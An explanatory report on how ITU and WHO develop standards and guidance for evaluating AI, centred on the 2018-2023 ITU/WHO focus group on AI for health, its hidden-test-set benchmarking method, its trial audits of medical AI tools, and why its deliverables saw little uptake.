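# UN technical agencies as venues for international AI evaluation standards

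## What UN technical agencies are and how they make a standard

The United Nations system includes fifteen specialized agencies, each with its own founding treaty, member states and budget. Several of them exist to settle technical questions that no country can settle alone. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) keeps telephone networks, radio services and video formats compatible across borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments on disease and treatment, and the World Meteorological Organization coordinates how national weather services measure the atmosphere and share data. A permanent UN forum of governments in Geneva writes safety regulations for cars and trucks. All four bodies now write rules or guidance relevant to testing artificial intelligence, because AI is used to read X-rays, forecast storms, steer vehicles and answer questions from the public.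 Governments that buy or license these products want to know how well they work.

An evaluation standard is a published, agreed document that sets out how to test an AI system, what to measure and how to report the result. A benchmark is narrower, consisting of a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A standard may specify a benchmark in full, give rules that any benchmark should follow, or list qualities to check without fixing a test. Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Organizers therefore often keep a hidden test set, which developers never see.

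### Who belongs to ITU, and what it costs

Twenty states founded ITU's predecessor in Paris in 1865. According to ITU's *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*, their delegates had spent two and a half months negotiating common tariffs, procedures and technology for international telegrams. The organization later took on telephones, radio and satellites. ITU's members now include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations.

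Its standardization sector, ITU-T, produces standards called Recommendations. Study groups, which are standing committees that each cover one field, draft them. Restivo's *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)* lists ten study groups, in fields ranging from security to environment and climate. Study Group 21, which covers multimedia and cable television, also does some of ITU-T's work on testing AI models.

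States provide most of ITU's funding. ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) puts their contributions at CHF 113.2 million of the CHF 160.1 million total for 2026. Companies can also pay to take part as sector members. According to ITU, membership in ITU-T costs CHF 31,800 a year and lets a company attend every ITU-T meeting, from the start of a standard to its end. An associate pays CHF 10,600 and takes part in one study group. Universities pay CHF 3,975. Small firms can join as associates for CHF 3,975, or half that in developing countries, if they have fewer than 250 employees and revenues under CHF 15 million, the ceiling given in ITU's *Terms & Conditions*.

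These sums are trivial for a large AI developer but less so for a small testing laboratory. The budget includes an expected CHF 5.9 million from ITU-T sector members in 2026, equal to about 187 full fees.

### The route to a Recommendation

New subjects often begin in a focus group, a temporary group open to anyone from an ITU member country who will contribute actively, including people outside ITU. ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024) gives the current rules for these groups, which ITU-T's advisory committee proposed in January 2024. At least four member organizations from different countries must promise support before a group starts. The group usually runs for 9 to 12 months, which its parent group (normally a study group) can extend, and it agrees its reports by consensus.

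Those reports are not standards. ITU explains that a report becomes a Recommendation only if the parent study group takes it through its own approval procedure. According to the people who drafted the 2024 rules, focus group participants often had no experience writing technical specifications, so study groups commonly had to rework what they received.

A focus group is optional. The formal work starts when a study group opens a work item, an entry in its work programme with a title, a scope, an editor and a target date. Under the draft revision of the working methods that ITU (2026) put before its members in January 2026, at least two members must back a new item and name experts to work on it. If nobody submits a written contribution for 18 months, the group normally drops the item. The rapporteur, who leads the drafting, bases the text on members' written contributions, and ITU staff handle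 administration and editing. Two committed companies can therefore be enough to get a subject onto the programme, if the meeting agrees. Formal work on a subject doesn't start until a member takes it up, even if many people outside ITU are worried about it.

When the drafters think a text is ready, the study group decides at a meeting whether it is mature enough for final review. ITU-T calls a positive decision "consent". Most texts then go through the alternative approval process (AAP), the faster of two routes. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) contains the rules, and the edition of the rules in force since January 2024 left the process unchanged, according to ITU (2024).

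The director of ITU-T's secretariat announces the draft, and member states and sector members have four weeks to comment, a period known as the last call. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation at the end of the four weeks. If substantive comments arrive, the chair of the study group can either hold the draft for the next study group meeting or have experts revise it and then open an additional three-week review. Any substantive comment during that review sends the draft to a meeting.

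At the meeting, delegates try to reach unopposed agreement. If they can't, the text still passes unless more than one of the member states present opposes it. Companies can comment and argue throughout, but only states decide at this last stage. A state may ask for four more weeks to decide, and a member that has concerns but does not want to block the text can have a short note attached to it. After approval, the secretariat notifies the members, posts the text online and publishes the edited version.

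This process takes two months on average and five weeks at the quickest, according to ITU's *Standards approval*. Until the mid-1990s, approval and publication took around four years. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) records a recent example, a Recommendation on benchmarks for foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Study Group 21 consented to it on 24 January 2025, and it was approved on 16 March, 51 days later. These figures exclude drafting, which can take much longer.

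The drawback of this speed is that silence counts as approval in the last call, so a draft will pass even if nobody outside its drafting circle reads it. Members also have a lot to read. In a single notice in August 2025, ITU listed 54 texts under the fast route, 25 of them newly approved. Approval is therefore good evidence that no member objected strongly enough to stop a text, but weak evidence that many members wanted it and almost no evidence of whether anyone will use it.

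ITU (2025) told members that the fast route is for texts without policy or regulatory implications, which therefore need no formal consultation of governments. Texts with such implications go through the traditional approval process, in which ITU formally consults governments. If a draft on the fast route reaches a study group meeting, a single state can take it off that route by declaring that it has policy or regulatory implications. A modest technical checklist for AI testing can be approved in two months, but a test that governments intend to write into law should go through the slower traditional process.

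Outsiders see the finished standards but little of the work that leads to them. ITU-T used to sell its standards, but made them free online after a trial from January to October 2007, Microwave Journal reported. Developing countries had bought exactly 500 copies the year before and downloaded some 300,000 once access was free, according to figures that Government Technology published from the head of ITU-T's secretariat. Anyone can now download nearly all of the more than 6,000 Recommendations in force, although ITU excludes some texts it shares with other standards bodies.

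Only members can read working documents. The restriction can cover even text that is public elsewhere. In October 2025 ITU circulated a copy of its fast-route rules to one study group as a document for member accounts (ITU, 2025), although anyone can download the same Recommendation as a free PDF (ITU, 2024). Restricted access is a loss for AI evaluation, because a researcher who reads a finished test standard cannot look up which company proposed a metric or what the drafters rejected, and can comment during the last call only through a member.

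### How WHO issues guidance

WHO's constitution took effect in 1948, and WHO describes its purpose as giving everyone "an equal chance to live a healthy life". It had 194 member states in January 2025, when President Trump sent formal notice that the US would leave. *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (Ahmad, 2025) reported that the departure was due a year later.

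A company cannot pay to join WHO as it can ITU. An international business association may gain a status that lets it attend meetings of the governing bodies without a vote, but a single firm may not. WHO staff choose the outside experts who work on a guidance document. These experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of a government or employer, and must disclose their financial and other interests before they begin. Staff can limit the role of anyone with a conflict of interest or exclude that person. Under the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which member states adopted in 2016, companies may give WHO information and evidence, but WHO must protect its setting of norms and standards from undue influence.

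For a formal WHO guideline, staff frame the questions and commission a systematic review of published research. A panel of outside experts weighs the evidence and writes the recommendations, an internal committee checks the method, and WHO issues the document under its own name. Governments do not vote on the text, and there is no last call in which a member can hold it up. Guidance without formal recommendations goes through a lighter version of this process.

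ITU-T lets interested parties write the text and relies on objections from other members to catch mistakes, while WHO tries to keep interested parties away from the drafting and stakes its own reputation on the result. Both approaches have drawbacks for AI, because many of the people who know the newest systems best work for the firms that sell them. ITU-T gets their knowledge but also their commercial interests, and WHO loses some of that knowledge by screening out those interests.

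### Legal force, and why people comply without it

An ITU-T Recommendation becomes binding only when a government adopts it in national law, as ITU acknowledges. The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty, but under the clauses that ITU publishes, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it treaty status, and network operators should follow the relevant Recommendations "to the greatest extent practicable".

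WHO guidance is voluntary in the same way, although WHO has a stronger power in reserve. Article 21 of its constitution allows the assembly of member states to adopt binding regulations on a short list of subjects, and the list includes standards for diagnostic procedures in international use. States that do not want to be bound can opt out. The assembly has used the article only for the naming of diseases and for the control of epidemics. (The UN's vehicle regulations are another matter, since they bind the countries that choose to apply them.)

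Voluntary documents gain force when somebody with power over a product uses them. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute, a regulator can accept test results that follow it as evidence of safety, and a hospital or ministry can require those results in a tender. In health, a ministry may copy a WHO recommendation into its national treatment rules, or a donor may pay only for products that WHO has recommended.

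Some standards spread without any of this, and ITU's best-known example is the video format H.264. In 2001, experts from ITU-T formed a joint team with experts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two standards bodies whose members are national standards organizations and committees. The team wrote H.264, and ITU-T approved it in May 2003. The standard specifies the format of compressed video and how devices must turn it back into pictures, but not how to compress it, so manufacturers could compete on compression methods.

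The makers of the Blu-ray format required every player to decode H.264. Broadcasters adopted it for high-definition television, phone makers built it into their chips, and in 2016 the engineers who write the internet's technical standards made it one of two formats that every browser must support for video calls. H.264 spread even though patent holders charged royalties on it the whole time.

ITU says its Recommendations are generally followed because of their quality and because they guarantee that networks can connect. A phone that could not decode H.264, for example, would fail to play much of the video on the internet, and its buyers would soon notice. A developer who ignores an AI test standard still has a product that runs, and may be better off without a published score if the score would have been poor. Demand for an AI test standard therefore has to come from someone other than the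 developer.

### What a usable evaluation standard needs

ITU-T also published a way to test H.264. A companion Recommendation, H.264.1, supplies sample video files and the correct output for each, so anyone who builds a decoder can run the files and compare the results. This arrangement has nearly everything a usable evaluation standard needs, but it is harder to apply to AI.

- A defined task with test data. For a video decoder the task is to turn these particular files into pictures. For an AI system the standard has to specify the job (say, finding a given disease in a given kind of scan, in a given population) and then supply cases, or at least fix how a tester should collect them. Two testers with different cases will get different answers about the same product.

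- A metric. A decoder's output either matches the reference or it does not. An AI system is right some of the time, and the choice of measure can change the verdict. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate and finds no patients at all. For that reason medical tests report sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the test catches, separately from specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears.

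- A pass mark or a reporting rule. Some standards fix a minimum score. Others leave the threshold to the user and fix what a tester must disclose, such as the number of cases and the margin of error. The disclosure matters a good deal: 90 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%, whereas 900 out of 1,000 narrow the range to about 88% to 92%.

- A body that runs the test. A manufacturer can check its own decoder, since anybody can repeat the check with the same public files. Self-testing is much weaker evidence for AI, because the developer may have trained on the test cases or may publish only the best of many runs. A hidden test set needs a keeper whom developers and buyers both trust, with money to pay for new data when the old data leak.

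- Someone who asks for the result. This can be a regulator, a hospital, a purchasing agency, an insurer, or a developer's own customers.

An ITU-T Recommendation can contain the task, the data, the metric and the pass mark. ITU's 2026 draft working methods define the text of a Recommendation broadly enough to include test images and software, and the fast-route rules require drafters to submit any such material with the draft. But ITU-T publishes its Recommendations, so test images included in one cannot be kept secret. The fast-route rules also discourage amendments for at least two years after approval in most cases, which suits a video format better than a set of AI test questions that next year's models may find easy. ITU-T has no product-testing laboratory and no authority over buyers, so a Recommendation on AI testing depends on others to run the test and require the result.

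## The ITU/WHO focus group on AI for health: its method and its tests

Between 2018 and 2023, ITU and WHO tried to build a testing system for medical AI, including secret test data and a place to run the tests, neither of which a Recommendation can supply. ITU-T's Study Group 16, the predecessor of Study Group 21, created the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) at a meeting in Ljubljana in July 2018. Researchers had recently published programs that matched specialists at narrow tasks, such as classifying photographs of skin lesions, but hospitals and regulators had no common way to check whether a program would do as well on other patients.

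ITU's *Terms of Reference* (2018) set the group eight goals. Some were loose, such as hosting a global dialogue, but one was to develop open benchmarks "targeted to become international standards". The group was meant to run tests as well as describe them. Its planned tasks included collecting health data, testing candidate algorithms for particular uses and reporting the results.

Study Group 16 gave the focus group two years from its first meeting, held at WHO in Geneva in September 2018, with the option of an extension. According to the group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* (2025), work ended on 30 September 2023, three years after the original term ran out.

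### Who took part, and who paid

Anyone could join the group for free. It held 19 full meetings, six of them online because of the pandemic and the others in cities from Zanzibar to Shanghai. Attendance ranged from 61 to 194 and averaged about 126, according to figures ITU published. ITU also says that more than 1,000 experts worked together regularly over the five years. The attendance figures suggest a much smaller core, although much of the work took place in online calls between meetings.

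Thomas Wiegand of Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, chaired the group, and his colleagues did much of its work. In May 2021, Fraunhofer staff were editing or co-editing eight of the group's 25 general documents planned or in progress, according to ITU's *Report of the 12th meeting (Meeting L) of the Focus Group* (2021).

Seven working groups wrote guidance on matters that affect all medical AI, including ethics, regulation, data handling and clinical evaluation. The 24 topic groups each took one medical use and were supposed to turn the guidance into a concrete test. A volunteer "driver" led each topic group. Makerere University in Uganda supplied the driver for malaria, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for bacterial infections and the Chinese company Tencent for endoscopy. Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker, led the group designing a benchmark for symptom checkers.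 Firms with a product to sell were thus helping to write the test for it, which is normal at ITU-T but at odds with the aim of WHO's rules for expert panels.

Two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, paid for much of what volunteers could not provide. ITU credits the grants in particular with supporting the meetings that people from poorer countries attended and the development of the group's software platform.

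### How a test was meant to run

*WHO and ITU establish benchmarking process for artificial intelligence in health* (Wiegand, Krishnamurthy et al., 2019) announced the plan in *The Lancet* in March 2019. The title was premature, because the process had not yet been established. According to a Fraunhofer HHI summary (2019), developers would be able to submit models to an online platform once the procedure was in place, and the first trial run was still two months away.

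Wiegand, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Whitepaper for the ITU/WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, set out the steps in more detail:

1. A topic group chooses a medical task and the measures for scoring it, such as sensitivity and specificity. One possible task is telling tumour tissue from other tissue in images of stained samples.
2. The topic group gathers test cases that nobody has published and checks them for bias and quality. Qualified specialists label each case, and their labels serve as the correct answers.
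3. Developers train their models and submit them to an online platform.
4. After a regulatory assessment, the platform runs each model on the hidden cases, compares its answers with the labels and produces a report.

The group's main document on evaluation, ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), treats this computer test as one stage in a cycle. A model that does well moves on to clinical trials or field tests. If it then goes into use, monitoring identifies the kinds of patient it fails on, and the organizers add similar cases to the next test set. A companion document on clinical evaluation, ITU (2023), covers the evidence needed at each stage. Developers should describe the data behind the model, report its performance on independent data from elsewhere and compare it with standard care. A clinical study should then use a relevant comparator and measure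 an outcome that matters to patients.

Most of the practical advice concerns the test data. Adding more cases helps little if they are the wrong cases, so the organizers should first decide which population the tool is for and then collect a set number of cases from each subgroup, such as female smokers aged 70 to 80. ITU admits that such a plan can cover only the factors its designers already know about, and monitoring after release partly addresses this.

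Organizers have to keep the test images secret as well as the answers, since a developer who has seen the unlabelled images can have people label them by hand, or learn something from how the cases are distributed. Organizers also have to limit how often each developer may submit. Otherwise a developer can make small changes and keep whatever raises the score, without ever seeing a test case.

ITU compared three ways to run a test under these conditions. In the simplest, the developer uploads the finished model to a closed environment with no internet connection, and the platform returns only the results. This protects the test data well, but companies may not want to hand over a valuable product, and some commercial products are hard to package for upload.

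The model can instead stay on the developer's computers, with the platform sending it cases over the internet and collecting the answers. The developer keeps its trade secrets but gets a copy of the test. The organizers therefore need new cases for every round. They also have to test all competing models at the same time, because a company could otherwise record the cases through one product and train another on them.

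A federated design sends the model to the data, for example at several hospitals, and returns only the scores. This should ease the privacy problem, because patient records never leave the hospital. But the organizers have to stop data holders from copying the model or altering images to make a competitor's product fail.

This advice is sound, and a national regulator or a hospital group could follow most of it. But the document, like other focus group reports, is not a standard, and ITU lets Recommendations cite it only as background reading. It also leaves the choice of metrics and test data for each disease to the topic groups, so a tester evaluating a particular product has to rely on what those groups produced.

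### What the group ran

Fraunhofer HHI's *First proof-of-concept benchmarking run presented in ITU/WHO Focus Group* (2019) reported that the histopathology topic group, which dealt with images of tissue samples, presented the first run at the Geneva meeting of 29 May to 1 June 2019. The announcement gave no scores and named no models, so it is evidence of little more than that the procedure could work on a small scale. ITU's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Health Standardized Assessment Framework*, held in Berlin in January 2020, aimed to take the next technical steps by setting up a test environment and defining procedures.

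The best-documented tests came later that year in *ML4H Auditing*, where Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) applied the group's draft guidance to three existing tools. One looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Another used the sizes of brain regions, along with age and sex, to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy older adults. The third sorted images of white blood cells to help diagnose leukaemia. The auditors had put out a call for participants and picked developers who could share both the model and test data.

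Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about the tool's purpose, data, metrics, and legal and ethical aspects, which took between half an hour and two hours. Engineers then ran the model and compared its errors across groups of patients, using open-source software that flags a group if its error rate is below 0.8 or above 1.25 times that of the largest group. They also added disturbances such as noise to the inputs and estimated which parts of an input influenced the model's output. The findings went onto a standard report card.

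A single accuracy figure would not have revealed the problems with the Alzheimer's tool. Its developers had excluded 1,472 of the 2,254 entries in two research datasets because the people had mild cognitive impairment or some other status, and they had not mentioned this in the questionnaire. Memory clinics see many such borderline patients. When the developers tried to include the mild cases, performance dropped significantly.

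The developers had kept no cases back for a final test, so the auditors retrained the model on three-quarters of the remaining people and tested it on the other 196. The retrained model missed 15% of the Alzheimer's cases from one dataset and 31% of those from the other. The developers had also used data from three European hospitals, but data protection rules kept those records out of the audit.

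The leukaemia tool did better, though on narrower evidence. All its images came from one laboratory in Munich, and nobody had yet tested it on images from any other. The dataset held no information about the patients, so the auditors could not compare its performance across patient groups. The model seemed to focus on the cell and ignore the background, as it should. Most disturbances to the images did not change its answers, but some made it more confident in wrong ones.

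These audits found weaknesses and took the developers little time. But they were not the independent benchmark the group had planned, because the developers chose the test data and knew what was in it. At least one developer, Christian Matek of the leukaemia project, was also a co-author of the paper. Oala and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how well the tools would generalize. They also could not check data quality, because they lacked the raw images. Such an audit can show that a developer has described a tool badly or tested it on the wrong people, but it gives a buyer little idea of how two tools compare.

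A second round of trial audits was more ambitious. ITU's *ML4H trial audits–Iteration 2.0 Playbook* (2022) listed eleven use cases and planned a team of eight auditors for each, with two from each of AI, medicine, regulation and ethics. Teams could have four auditors if there were too few volunteers, and a preliminary allocation for three of the topic groups already had only one auditor per field. Each team was supposed to deliver a report, a scientific paper and software to repeat its audit automatically.

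The teams could choose their own methods as long as they documented them, because the organizers wanted to compare approaches afterwards. That is a reasonable way to improve an audit method, but two audits from this round might not be comparable, and a standard would have to guarantee comparability.

ITU lists nine topic groups that took part in these later trial audits. The benefits it describes are mostly to documentation and software. The groups learned to describe their datasets consistently, and the platform's programmers got a list of features to add.

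The malaria group also held an open challenge, in which developers submitted models for scoring. It drew only a few entrants, and in May 2021 the group asked for help publicizing the next one. The group planned to use a new public dataset of blood smear images for the second challenge. Public data make a contest easier to enter, but using them meant giving up the hidden test set that the whole design depended on.

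The platform was built, and ITU calls it a running proof of concept. Its six packages cover shared services such as log-in, the collection and storage of medical data, labelling, training, evaluation and reporting. The evaluation package reused EvalAI, an open-source system for running AI contests. The training package let developers train a model on data at several sites without moving the data. The programmers also worked with a company, Inpher, on encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

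The focus group produced a lot of software for a group of its kind, and since the code is open, others can reuse it. But at the May 2021 meeting, the platform team still needed to find money for the computing power to run it as an operational testing service.

### One disease through the whole process

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can find it early by photographing the back of the eye, so detecting it is an obvious use for image software. The ophthalmology topic group went through most of the planned steps for this use, and the retinopathy tool that Oala's team audited in 2020 illustrates why each step is harder than it looks.

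The first step is to define the task. The developer, a company based in the United States and India, said the tool was meant to find out whether AI could detect the disease early and assist primary care. The model had learned only to separate normal retinas from diseased ones. Oala and colleagues pointed out that this does not test early detection, because a model can score well by recognizing advanced cases. A benchmark for early detection would need images that specialists had graded by stage, including enough early cases to measure how well a model detects them.

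The audit could not establish what kind of clinic the developer's images came from or how many ophthalmologists had labelled them. The developer had removed images that were too poor to grade, though a busy clinic will produce many of them. In 63.4% of the test cases, the record gave the duration of diabetes as zero years, and it was unclear whether those people had diabetes. Only 34.2% of the images came from women, and only six people had been diabetic for 30 years or more.

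The scores reflected these gaps. Error rates were highest for people over 70, perhaps because the data included few of them. The model also performed worse for men than for women. The method for highlighting which parts of an image influenced the model gave noisy results, which suggested that the model was not using relevant structures such as the arteries. Its performance held up fairly well under changes in brightness and motion blur, but less well under changes in contrast or random noise. The auditors advised recording which camera each site used, because differences between cameras can distort a model's results.

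A proper hidden test set would have dealt with most of this, and the topic group looked for one. By May 2021 its driver, Arun Shroff, had contacted EyePACS in the United States, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and INSIGHT, a British research hub for eye data. INSIGHT offered large anonymized datasets, but only after an application and a formal review, which were still under way. Shroff had given the platform team some images to configure the system, but these could not be used for the benchmark, which needed hidden data. According to ITU's minutes, he suggested that ITU and WHO might help him get clearance from the data holders.

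According to the group's final document, members had drafted an audit checklist, started to set up the benchmark on the platform, and created and entered a practice challenge. The challenge was apparently of the simpler type, in which entrants upload a file of predictions instead of the model. According to ITU, the group still had to test packaged models on actual images and obtain an undisclosed test set of eye photographs.

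### Symptom checkers

The group on symptom checkers, programs that ask patients about their complaints and suggest what might be wrong, got further on paper than most. Ada's *Progress towards an MVP to globally benchmark AI symptom assessments* quotes Wiegand as saying in January 2020 that the group seemed to be "actually cracking this nut".

Symptom checkers are harder to compare than products that read eye photographs. Medical images usually come in a common file format, so one set of test images will work with many products. A symptom checker relies on a patient's account, and each company has its own list of symptoms and its own way of asking about them. The group therefore needed a common format for describing patients before it could compare products.

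According to slides that ITU filed for the last full meeting, in July 2023, members built a web application in which doctors could enter test cases using SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of medical terms. They wrote guidelines for entering cases and had doctors curate sets of them. They also made some toy symptom checkers and a program that generates cases from a simple model of abdominal pain. These programs let the group try out its metrics before it received real products.

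The group's written specification had reached 202 pages by then. Its published version, ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment* (2023), covers the scientific, technical and administrative aspects of setting up the benchmark. It is a good starting point for anyone who wants to run one, but they would still need the cases. The group had chosen a design in which products stay with their makers and receive the cases over the internet, so doctors would have to write new cases for every round, and a specification can't determine who would pay them.

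### Data, law and volunteer time

Only 15 of the 24 topic groups progressed far enough to prepare a deliverable, according to ITU. The secretariat archived the unfinished work of the other nine, including the cardiovascular disease group and the histopathology group, which had run the first proof of concept. Members completed 36 deliverables across the project, fewer than they had planned. The ophthalmology group is among the 15, and so is the outbreak group, which also lacked test data at the end. The figure of 15 therefore counts groups that prepared documents, and the number of topics with a working benchmark on hidden data was certainly smaller.

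Medical test data are scarce partly because labelling them is expensive. The white paper by Wiegand and colleagues notes that only qualified specialists can label most medical data. Hospitals and companies also have strategic reasons not to share the data they own. The histopathology group planned a website where experts would label tissue images, but the images were supposed to remain secret and the experts had to see them. Members discussed restricting access to invited experts and showing each only a small set, but in May 2021 they had not found a reliable procedure.

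The bacterial infection group worked without outside data. Médecins Sans Frontières had developed a phone app that reads photographs of Petri dishes to help choose an antibiotic, and in May 2021 the group reported 99.97% accuracy. However, the developers had trained the model on only two of the many brands of antibiotic disc, and the group's driver expected the figure to change in other countries and settings. An independent benchmark is meant to measure that change. The pandemic had already delayed the group, and its work was eventually archived.

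Legal restrictions made the data shortage worse. Privacy law differs from country to country, and neither ITU nor WHO can order a hospital to share records, so each topic group had to negotiate its own access. Researchers in the group on predicting falls among older people spent months on applications in which they had to explain in detail how they would use the data.

Simulated data are a common way around such rules, and the outbreak group tried them. It was using a project on diarrhoeal disease in eThekwini, South Africa, to develop a test for software that detects disease outbreaks. When the group submitted its final document, the simulation was unfinished and the lawyers had not yet cleared even the simulated data for sharing, so ITU published the document without the simulation's results.

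Better-funded organizers might have overcome these obstacles with persistence, but the topic groups depended on people with other jobs. Luis Oala, the lead author of the 2020 audits, said at the May 2021 meeting that volunteers could write documents and get things started, but software needed people working on it continuously, which required money. He also wanted each topic group to put someone in charge of its tests on the platform. Participants worried that the platform would lose out to other initiatives if it did not become useful soon.

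The minutes of that meeting contain many other signs of strain. Four topic groups sent no update, and the dermatology group's documents had not changed for two years. The document on data requirements had no permanent editor, and the one on technical testing needed a co-editor and more reviewers. Several topic groups had to rewrite their work to fit a common template that ITU had approved only in November 2020, more than two years after the first meeting (ITU, 2020). Yet at the same meeting the focus group created three more topic groups, on fertility, sanitation and point-of-care diagnostics.

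The focus group's breadth was probably a mistake, though an open group finds it hard to turn away volunteers with new ideas, and the breadth did bring in people from countries that standards bodies often miss. One complete benchmark, with hidden data and published scores for several products, would have given regulators more evidence of whether the method worked than another handful of descriptions.

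The radiology group told the May 2021 meeting about a benchmarking platform at the NHS AI Lab, part of Britain's public health service. Developers had to register and provide evidence about their product before they could submit a model. They paid nothing, never saw the test data, and could use the resulting report in an application for official certification. The process was close to the workflow in the focus group's white paper, but it also gave companies a reason to take part. The radiology group had contacted the lab and was waiting for an answer, and its driver asked whether ITU could help.

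The group's method was built for models that do one or a few specific jobs, such as classifying an image, where an expert can supply the right answer in advance. ITU concedes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, became popular when the group was close to its end and that the group did not address them. By then, people were starting to put medical questions to general chatbots, which can answer almost anything and word the same answer in many ways. The symptom group's cases might be adapted to test these chatbots, but that work fell to the successor initiative that ITU and WHO launched in July 2023 with the World Intellectual Property Organization.

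## What became of the health focus group's work

When the focus group closed in September 2023, it passed its 36 documents to its parent study group for use in developing standards on AI in health. ITU-T could give the documents more authority by approving them as Recommendations, and WHO could by issuing them as its own guidance. WHO issued two of the most general texts, but ITU-T appears to have approved none.

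### Stalled in the study group

The documents reappeared in January 2025 at the first meeting of Study Group 21. ITU's *Temporary Documents (WP2)* (2025) lists at least 15 drafts from the focus group, but 14 of them were for technical papers, which ITU publishes for information only. Several topic groups' documents, meant as the basis for benchmarks, apparently came back under titles such as "Gap analysis of AI for radiology".

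The only draft Recommendation was a glossary, which the focus group had finished more than two years earlier as ITU's *Common unified terms in artificial intelligence for health* (2022). Agreed definitions make test reports easier to compare, but the glossary does not include any tests.

None of these drafts got through the meeting. According to ITU (2025), the study group consented to 43 Recommendations in two weeks. Its digital health experts supplied two of them, on colour in telemedicine images and on occupational health platforms, and finalized no technical papers. The AI experts in the same study group submitted 16 drafts for consent, including the benchmark for foundation models, so the procedure itself was not the obstacle.

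In July 2025 a smaller meeting consented to five more texts, again none from the focus group. With the results, ITU (2025) published the digital health experts' agenda for August, which listed about a dozen drafts but not the glossary. The United Kingdom had submitted a paper on the focus group's documents in June, but only ITU members can read it (ITU, 2025). ITU's *Report of Working Party 2/21 (Geneva, 6-17 October 2025)* (2025) is also restricted to members, so outsiders cannot see what the experts have since decided, if anything.

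The most likely explanation is that no member wanted the job. A Recommendation needs members to back and edit it, but many of the people who wrote the focus group's documents worked for universities, hospitals and start-ups that did not take part in the study group. Members active in digital health have other priorities. The University of Tokyo and the Japanese electronics company OKI, for example, support ITU's *Requirements on Colour Data Representation for AI Development and Utilization*, a draft with a target date of October 2026. It covers the colour data in medical images that developers use for AI, and a buyer could not use it to find out how well a model reads those images.

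### What WHO issued under its own name

WHO published its guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in June 2021, and the focus group included it among its own deliverables in 2022. The guidance sets out six principles, including human autonomy, transparency and equity. The campaign group Privacy International reviewed the guidance at WHO's request. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the group called the guidance thorough but warned that its effect would depend on whether governments and health workers were willing to apply it. It also thought WHO had not challenged the assumption that AI makes health systems more efficient, for which there was little evidence.

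The focus group released its regulatory considerations as a document in 2022, and WHO published them in October 2023. WHO advises regulators and developers on documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and cooperation. It wants developers to show that a model works on independent data, but it doesn't specify a dataset or a minimum score.

The text on clinical evaluation is the most useful of the three to a tester, and it remained an ITU document. The focus group approved *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) in March 2023, two and a half years after the first workshop on it. People from NICE (the British body that assesses treatments for the health service), New Zealand's health ministry, several universities, Fraunhofer HHI and Ada Health wrote it. It divides evaluation into four phases: the model's purpose, its performance on data, its performance in clinical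 studies, and monitoring after release. A hospital could use the checklist at the end, which covers all four phases, to question a supplier.

| Document | Focus group version | WHO version | Draft in ITU-T, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 2022 | June 2021 | Technical paper |
| Regulatory considerations | 2022 | October 2023 | Technical paper |
| Clinical evaluation | March 2023 | None known | Technical paper |
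| Glossary | September 2022 | None known | Recommendation |

There is little evidence that anyone has used these documents. Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that studies the internet and its use, reprinted the regulatory text as a book chapter, WHO's *Regulatory considerations on Artificial Intelligence for health* (2025). Officials and researchers have certainly read and cited the guidance, but no regulator seems to require a test based on these documents, and no health ministry or hospital seems to ask for one when it buys software.

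Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) offer one reason in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*. They found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems and scored each for quality. They rated the 2021 WHO guidance as high quality overall but gave it 3 out of 7 for implementability, which includes feasibility, cost and likely barriers. Of the 19 frameworks, 17 scored 3 or lower for implementability.

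### Why device regulators' documents travelled further

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include regulators from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Brazil, writes common guidance for its members to apply at home. In 2017 it published a method for the clinical evaluation of medical software. Under this method, a manufacturer has to show that the software's output is meaningfully linked to the disease, that the software computes it correctly, and that it serves its purpose in the intended patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the text as its own guidance that December.

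In October 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published its own ten in January 2025.

The clinical evaluation text from ITU's health focus group (FG-AI4H) takes its definitions of safety, effectiveness and intended use from IMDRF, and another of the group's deliverables maps IMDRF's essential principles onto AI software. Examples of IMDRF borrowing from the focus group are hard to find.

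The regulators' documents are hardly more exact than the focus group's, and they contain no hidden test set or general pass mark. But regulators decide which products companies may sell, so a manufacturer preparing an application has to read their documents. The FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI by early 2025.

Regulatory review does produce pass marks, one product at a time. In April 2018, three months before ITU created the focus group, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. The maker had enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The targets, fixed in advance, were more than 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the program reached 87% and 91%. When the focus group closed five years later, it still had no hidden set of test images for the disease.

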